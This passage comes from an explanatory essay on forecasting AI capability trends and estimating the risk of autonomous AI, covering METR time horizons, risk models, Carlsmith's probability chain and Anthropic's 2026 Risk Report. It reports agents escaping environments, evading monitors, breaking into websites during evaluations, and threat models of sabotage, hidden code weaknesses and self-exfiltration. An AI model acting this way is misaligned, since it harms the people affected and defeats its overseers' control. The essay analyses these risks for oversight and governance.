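A lasting change in the growth rate can matter just as much. After two years, a horizon that doubles every 131 days would also be more than three times as long as one that doubles every 196 days. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on its own capability index had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but was unsure of the cause, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once trial-and-error training used a large share of the computing budget and could no longer expand so quickly. METR's November figure, equivalent to tenfold growth a year, shows no slowdown yet.

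### Thresholds outside AI

Physicists have used a smooth trend to predict a sudden change. In late 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago built the first nuclear reactor from layers of graphite and uranium. As they added layers, they measured the neutrons and plotted a quantity that would fall to zero when the reactor could sustain a chain reaction. From the plot, they predicted this would happen at about the 56th layer. They added one layer beyond that, and the reactor worked on 2 December. The forecast was reliable because they knew from theory which quantity to plot and that zero marked the threshold. No comparable theory gives the time horizon at which an AI agent could escape human control.

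Some trends are steady enough to extrapolate without such a precise theory. Nguyen and Fithian note that people have compared the time-horizon graph to the Keeling Curve, the record of carbon dioxide in the air above Hawaii. The yearly average rose from about 339 parts per million in 1980 to 354 in 1990. A straight line through those values reaches 400 in about 2019, and the actual average passed 400 in 2015. Carbon dioxide accumulates over decades, so one year's emissions can change the total only slightly, whereas an AI company can change its training method within months.

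A new method made the cost of reading a human genome fall much faster than its earlier trend. The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimated the cost at about $95 million in 2001 and $7 million in late 2007. Extrapolating that trend would have put the cost at $1,500 in about 2027. Laboratories then switched to machines that read millions of fragments of DNA at once, and the cost fell below $1,500 in 2015.

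The clock speeds of computer processors rose exponentially for decades, and around 2000 Intel expected its new design to reach 10 gigahertz. But the chips became too hot, and speeds stalled at just under 4 gigahertz in 2004. Twenty years later, the fastest desktop processors ran at about 6 gigahertz. Manufacturers continued to improve performance by putting several processors on one chip, so a forecast of useful computing power was more accurate than one of clock speed.

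Nuclear weapons show how badly extrapolating a trend can fail when a technology depends on a new physical process. The best military explosives of the early 1940s were less than twice as powerful as TNT for the same weight. The Hiroshima bomb released over 3,000 times as much energy as its own weight of TNT. No one could have predicted this from a graph of chemical explosives, but physicists who understood nuclear fission had seen the possibility several years earlier.

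Each of these forecasts depended on whether the process behind the trend stayed the same. AI forecasters can therefore look for changes in training methods, computing budgets and how agents work together, any of which could make the old doubling time obsolete before the change appears in the data.

### From a time horizon to a date for automated research

Forecasters use time horizons as inputs to broader forecasting models that predict when AI will automate AI research. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's group extrapolated time horizons with a doubling time that keeps getting shorter. The group later built the more detailed AI Futures Model. A METR researcher published a simplified version of it, according to METR's February progress report (2026).

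Such models need assumptions that a time-horizon graph does not supply. One is how much AI speeds up its own development. Suppose the first doubling from 12 hours takes 131 days, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings is

131 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 days

| Horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| One working month | 500 days | 430 days |
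| One working year | 970 days | 710 days |
| Ten working years | 1,400 days | 890 days |

The two forecasts differ by only 70 days for a month's work but by more than 500 days for ten years' work. The shrinking version also reaches an infinite horizon after 1,310 days, in 2029. An infinite horizon could mean that length has stopped making tasks harder, though the formula can't show whether that is possible. It would not mean that AI had unlimited abilities.

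The forecaster also has to choose the horizon at which AI could replace researchers. Raising it from a month to ten years adds almost seven doublings, or about two and a half years at 131 days each, so this choice can change the forecast date more than any of the measurement errors above. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If the best agents had a 40-hour horizon in November 2026, their horizon would reach about five months by then if it doubled every 110 days, or a little over one month if it doubled every 196. Neither figure measures whether an agent could choose a good research question.

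In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) argues more broadly that AI capability has no natural unit comparable to a degree of temperature, so whether progress is "exponential" depends on the measure. Nguyen and Fithian's results partly support him. They estimated each system's ability on a scale that doesn't use units of time, and found that it rose almost linearly with the logarithm of METR's time horizons. Steady progress on their scale therefore looks exponential when measured in hours.

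This objection applies to claims about how much AI has improved, but it matters less for forecasting when agents will pass a particular test. For a task that existing systems sometimes complete, either scale would give nearly the same date, because both would rank the systems in nearly the same order. For an ability that no system has shown, the forecaster still has to decide where it belongs on the scale. A forecast of uncontrolled replication, for example, could use success rates on its separate steps, such as renting computers and passing identity checks, without converting them into months of human work.

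## From measured capability to probability of harm

A trend might show that AI agents will be able to copy themselves to rented computers by next year. It would not give the probability that one of them will do so and cause harm, which also depends on whether an agent tries, whether it gets the chance and whether safeguards stop it. METR sorts its evidence about harmful agents inside AI companies in a similar way, under "means", "motive" and "opportunity", according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. For an agent already in use,

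expected incidents = runs × P(able) × P(tries | able) × P(has access | tries) × P(safeguards fail | has access)

Suppose a developer runs an agent a million times. The agent is always able to break out of its environment, but it tries to in only one run in 1,000. It has the necessary access in one of every 100 attempts, and it gets past the safeguards in one of every 100 attempts where it has that access. The expected number of incidents is 0.1. A second agent has the same test scores but tries ten times as often and runs with the safeguards switched off. The expected number is 100, a thousand times as many.

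Agents differ considerably in how often they attempt unauthorised actions. In the UK AI Security Institute's July tests, a run with Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely to include them as one with GPT-5.6 Sol. The terms also affect each other, because a more capable agent may be better at finding access and avoiding monitors.

### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI systems

Reactor analysts estimate the chance of an accident from the failure rates of pumps and valves. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain that this method does not carry over directly to AI because a neural network has no separate parts whose failures an analyst could count and combine. It can also fail in ways missing from the analyst's diagram of possible failures. They compare assessing such a system to modelling a control system that might rewrite its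 own logic while running.

Their framework starts from a list of the system's "aspects" instead of its parts. The aspects cover what the system can do, what it knows, what it has access to and which areas of society it could affect. Assessors trace paths from these aspects to possible harms. They also work backwards from a harm, such as a long power cut, to what a system would need to cause it. Rasmussen's team worked backwards in the same way from a melted core, but an AI assessor has many more outcomes to consider.

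The assessors, who may work for a developer, an outside evaluator or a regulator, supply the numbers. They draw on test results, inspection of the model's internal workings and experience with comparable systems. For each risk, they choose a likelihood band and a severity band and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the bands into a report card.

Wisakanto and colleagues use bands, which may each cover a factor of ten, because no failure records could support a more precise figure. The uncertainty grows quickly when a path has several steps. If each of three steps has a probability between 1% and 10%, the whole path has a probability between one in a million and one in a thousand. A regulator with a limit of one in 100,000 could not tell whether the system met it. The framework's main advantage is that it makes assessors look for paths they might have missed and record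 why they dismissed others. Another assessor can then challenge a particular assumption instead of the final grade.

### From benchmark scores to expected damage

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, December 2025) surveyed other risk estimates and found that most public ones stop at measuring what a model can do. It argues that a capability score should be one input to a risk model, which should also contain a scenario that leads step by step from the AI model to the harm. Researchers had usually built scenarios and estimated probabilities separately, so they tended to quantify whatever they could measure, whether or not it mattered most to the scenario.

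Malcolm Murray and colleagues proposed a method in 2025 that connects measured capability to probability of harm. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, analysts choose a scenario and use historical data to estimate its risk without AI. Experts then look at a model's benchmark scores and estimate how much the model would change each step of the scenario. The analysts fit a probability distribution to the experts' answers and draw from it repeatedly, as reactor analysts do with failure rates. The result is a range for the expected damage per year.

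In a companion study, Steve Barrett and colleagues applied the method to cyberattacks. They used scores from Cybench, a benchmark of tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, a benchmark that uses flaws in real software. Human experts and language models playing the part of experts used the scores to estimate changes in the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one makes, the chance of success at each step and the damage done. They found that AI increased the risk across the types of attack they covered. In some scenarios AI let attackers do something new, and in others it let them attack more often or let less skilled people take part.

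Suppose 100 attackers each make ten attempts a year, 1% of the attempts succeed and each success costs $1 million. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If experts think a model would raise the number of attackers by half, double the attempts, double the success rate and add a fifth to the damage, the new figure is

150 × 20 × 0.02 × $1.2 million = $72 million a year

Each change is at most a factor of two, but together they multiply the damage by more than seven. If the experts have overestimated each of the four new quantities by a factor of two, the true figure is a sixteenth of their estimate, or $4.5 million, which is less than the damage without AI.

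The link between score and harm is still a judgement, and no one can yet check it against a long record of attacks in which AI's contribution is known. Using language models as experts makes the method cheaper, but a hundred answers from similar models are much weaker evidence than a hundred independent opinions. The method also depends on a historical baseline. Analysts have decades of records of criminals breaking into networks, but very few of AI agents doing so against their developers' wishes. To apply the method to dangerous AI autonomy, they would have to replace the number of attackers with the number of agents that attempt such break-ins, which hacking benchmarks do not measure.

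### What risk modellers disagree about

Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance to list the unsolved problems, many of which concern data. Participants thought benchmarks were useful for showing that an ability exists, but not how likely anyone is to use it. Models reach the maximum score, detect that they are being tested, or have trained on similar tasks. Developers also report results in different formats, which makes models hard to compare.

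Records of attacks involving AI can be incomplete. Companies may publicise successes and leave out failures, and reports often don't say which tools an AI system used or how much of the attack was a person's work. Estimates of the damage also vary so widely between sources that analysts struggle to test a risk model against past incidents. As criminals come to use AI for routine work, researchers will have fewer attacks made without it to use as a baseline, so they may have to recruit people and compare how well they do with and without a model.

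Experts can fill some of the gaps, but their opinions depend on these same data. An expert who has seen only benchmark scores cannot independently check whether those scores predict harm.

The participants also had no agreed way to draw the model. Event trees suit events that happen in a clear order. A Bayesian network, in which each variable's probability depends on the variables that influence it, can represent a shared cause, such as a flaw that weakens two safeguards at once. But an analyst has to supply a probability for every combination of influences, which means 1,024 probabilities for a variable with ten yes-or-no influences. A standard Bayesian network also cannot contain loops, so it can't directly show attackers and defenders responding to each other. If two groups model the same risk with different diagrams, it is hard to tell whether their answers differ because of the evidence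 or the diagrams.

In most current models, analysts assume that the inputs are independent instead of estimating how they are related. A model with five inputs has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten inputs has 45. Adding inputs can therefore make a model less accurate if the analyst has no evidence about how they are related.

### Carlsmith's chain of probabilities

The best-known decomposition of the risk from autonomous AI is by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He divided the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each one on the assumption that all the earlier ones had happened:

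| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their strategic situation | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
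| Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

These are Carlsmith's own judgements, not measurements, and he later raised the total to over 10%. Reviewers who estimated probabilities for the same steps gave totals from less than one in 100,000 to more than three in four. Using the same steps did little to bring estimates of the risk closer together, but it showed which steps people disagreed on.

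The chain also shows that progress in capability can settle little about the probability of harm. Someone who is certain that people can and will build such systems, the first two steps, but leaves the other four unchanged gets about 10%, only double Carlsmith's original figure. The remaining steps concern how the systems behave and how well people can control them.

Multiplying the steps gives the right answer only if each probability really takes the earlier steps into account. Suppose an analyst is unsure how dangerous the world is. Four steps each have a probability of 0.9 if it is dangerous and 0.1 if it is safe, and the two cases are equally likely. The average for each step is 0.5, and multiplying the averages gives

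0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06

But in the dangerous case all four steps happen with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, and in the safe case with probability 0.1⁴, or 0.0001. The true average is

(0.66 + 0.0001) / 2 ≈ 0.33

which is five times as high. The mistake is to keep using 0.5 after the first step. If the first step happens, the world is probably the dangerous one, so the second step has a probability of 0.82, the third 0.89 and the fourth 0.90. Multiplying these by the initial 0.5 gives 0.33 again.

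People find it hard to imagine that the early steps have happened and then revise their view of the later ones. Carlsmith warned that this difficulty, together with a reluctance to give any single step a very high probability, could make the estimated probability of a long chain too low. Combining experts' estimates can cause the same error. If one expert gives each of four steps a probability of 0.9 and another gives each 0.1, averaging their answers step by step and multiplying the results gives 0.06, while averaging their totals gives 0.33.

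Correlation can also lower the risk. Suppose capable agents arrive either quickly or slowly, and people prepare better if progress is quick enough to frighten them. If the two cases are equally likely, and one step towards harm has a probability of 0.9 when progress is quick and 0.1 when it is slow, while the next step has 0.1 and 0.9, the chance of both steps is 0.09. Multiplying their average probabilities gives 0.25. An analyst therefore needs a reason to expect correlation in a particular direction. For an AI agent that must avoid several monitors, one reason to expect a higher risk is that the same skill helps against all of them.

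### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Companies mostly avoid these calculations by setting capability thresholds, which they can use without knowing the probability of harm. Sixteen AI developers signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and companies have since published frameworks that list the abilities that would require stronger security or a pause in deployment. They set early-warning thresholds below the dangerous level to give themselves time to act.

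However, a capability threshold does not show how much risk remains after the precautions, or whether those precautions are in proportion to the danger. Jackson and colleagues also criticise vague wording such as "meaningful uplift" to someone building a weapon, which developers could interpret differently.

A numerical risk threshold would set the highest acceptable probability of a given harm. Touzet and colleagues outline one such system, in which developers model their risks, independent experts audit the models and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. Such a limit applies equally to all routes to the same harm, and effective safeguards help developers meet it. Setting one also requires society to decide openly how much risk to accept, as the NRC did with its goal for core damage.

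The case against risk thresholds is that nobody can reliably measure the risk. If reasonable analysts' estimates can differ by a factor of a thousand, a developer can choose assumptions that keep its estimate below the limit. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung considered risk thresholds better in principle but harder to evaluate. They recommended using them to help set capability thresholds, which would then guide most decisions.

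Suppose the limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of severe harm in a year, and assessors think a model with a certain ability would have a 1 in 100 chance of causing such harm under existing safeguards. The developer can then accept at most a 1% chance that its model has the ability, so it should set its early-warning threshold at the test score where assessors would put that chance at 1%. If a model with the ability would really have a 1 in 10 chance of causing harm, the threshold should be at the lower score where they would put the chance that it has the ability at 0.1%. The threshold still depends on a guess about how likely the ability is to lead to harm, but people can debate that guess before a release depends on it.

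Touzet and colleagues compared five fields, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all five combine probabilities with fixed requirements. Fixed requirements are harder to guarantee for AI, because developers train models instead of designing their internal logic. Some requirements would apply to the environment instead of the model, such as a rule that test agents must have no physical connection to the internet. That rule does not require anyone to estimate how often the agents would misuse a connection.

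### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is the fullest public example of a company's own judgement of risk. Its 186 pages cover the models Anthropic had on 15 July, including Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model used only internally. One part concerns misalignment, the possibility that a model with powerful access inside an organisation deliberately tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions.

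Anthropic divides misalignment into kinds it knows about, unknown kinds that appear across many situations, and unknown kinds that appear only in particular ones. For each, as the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, explains,

risk = P(it occurs) × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards do not prevent

This has the form of a probabilistic risk assessment, but Anthropic states its main claims in words. For example, it calls severe and widespread misalignment that it has not noticed "very unlikely", and says safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from it. One reader might take these to mean 5% and 60%, which gives a 2% chance that such misalignment exists and safeguards fail. Another might choose 1% and 70%, which gives 0.3%. Both readings are reasonable, but the resulting probabilities differ by a factor of nearly seven.

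The evidence comes from tests of the models' behaviour, monitoring of their use, experience with earlier models and experiments in which researchers trained models to misbehave. Much of this evidence depends on Anthropic's first claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to plan and act against oversight without leaving signs. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

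That makes the uncertainties correlated. Suppose the first claim has a 90% chance of being true. If it is true, the chance of unnoticed misalignment is 1% and the chance that safeguards fail is 20%. If it is false, those chances are 20% and 80%. Multiplying the average chance of misalignment by the average chance of safeguard failure gives about 0.8%, but the correct probability of both is about 1.8%, and nine tenths of that comes from the case where the claim is false.

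Mowshowitz accepts that the claim is probably true but doubts that Anthropic would notice if it were not. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and broke into real websites in three cases. The company found out only when the attack on Hugging Face prompted it to review old records. The break-in rate was low, about one in 47,000. The delay in discovery is more worrying, because an argument based on seeing no signs of misconduct depends on how well the monitoring detects it. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a filter against chemical and biological weapons.

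Anthropic also argues that it has considered enough ways for misalignment to cause a catastrophe. It lists eight, including sabotaging safety research, leaving hidden weaknesses in code and copying the model out of the company. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic designed its defences around these eight dangers, so dealing with them is weak evidence about a danger it didn't list. Anthropic's threat model covers intentional harm, but he thinks most of the damage at OpenAI in July was a side effect of agents pursuing other goals. Reactor analysts also faced the problem of whether their lists of dangers were complete.

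*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk from misaligned models "very low, but not fully negligible". In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated it "very low but not negligible". In August, Anthropic concluded that its arguments still supported "very low" but raised the rating to "low" because it had become less certain. Raising the rating was a sensible allowance for model error, but nobody can check whether the allowance is large enough because it isn't quantified.

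In the February report, Anthropic gives priority to forms of sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by 50% or more. That is a proportional increase, so a 50% rise would add half a percentage point if the original likelihood was 1%, and ten points if it was 20%.

### METR's reviews of automated research

Anthropic also assesses the risk that its models will automate research, especially AI research. Rapid progress could upset the balance of power between countries or produce dangerous systems before anyone has learned to control them. In February, Anthropic rated this risk "very low", based largely on a survey of 16 of its staff, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

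In the summary of that review, METR (2026) agreed with the rating but not with the argument for it. The survey was small, its questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of Claude Opus 4.6, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a major field in the months after its release. The second reason relies on a short record without failures, which is fairly good evidence when thousands of companies can use the model but would be much weaker if only its developer could.

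In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's ability. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR based this on the model's mistakes in following subtle instructions and choosing what to measure, the trend from earlier models, and a little extra information from Anthropic. When evaluators can no longer find an upper limit by testing, they have to rely more on a forecast that the next model will stay on trend.

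By August, Anthropic's own task-based tests were also close to their maximum. Its internal model scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, while Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. Anthropic now rated the risk from automated research "low". A news item on Webull, a brokerage site, reports that Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, and that it was less confident of this than before. Anthropic concluded that its models did not meet the threshold for additional safeguards.

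METR examined this conclusion with far more access than it had for its other reviews. Anthropic gave it a private version of the report, data on training and computing power, benchmark scores for internal models and interviews with staff. In November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Most of the evidence behind this judgement is not public. METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it.

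By contrast, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report to work from when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it. Reviewers with this access can find gaps in an argument but can't discover that the underlying data are wrong.

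Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold has two parts. AI capabilities must be improving, or be about to improve, twice as fast as their fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and automation must plausibly be the cause. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has sped up by a factor of 2, with a range of 1.3 to 3, so Anthropic could be above or below the threshold. Anthropic said in a filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

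Cotra also argues that doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Progress comes partly from more computing power, so if that grows no faster than before, software has to improve two to three times as fast. Better software requires both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the amount of work has to rise by the square of the software speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because easy discoveries run out, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12. If researchers' work counts for two thirds instead of half, the four-to-nine range falls to about three to five.

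A threshold does little if the company can move it when a model gets close. Anthropic revised the wording of this threshold between its February and August reports. Mowshowitz considers the new wording acceptable but no longer takes such thresholds literally. He expects a company to adjust a threshold if a model that crosses it seems harmless, and to treat a clearly dangerous model as having crossed one even if it has not. He would prefer companies to honour a threshold even when they think the model that crossed it should not count. Mowshowitz (2026) also points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's staff had not expected so much acceleration, and that one prominent forecaster had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

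METR's two conclusions are compatible, because a company sets an early-warning threshold below the dangerous level. Suppose there was an even chance that the July models had crossed the threshold, and a 1 in 500 chance of catastrophe if they had. The risk from that route would be 0.1%, or 2.5% if the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 20 instead. Some readers would call either figure "low", and Anthropic's rating and METR's summary don't give a probability, so readers can't tell which figure is closer to what Anthropic and METR meant.
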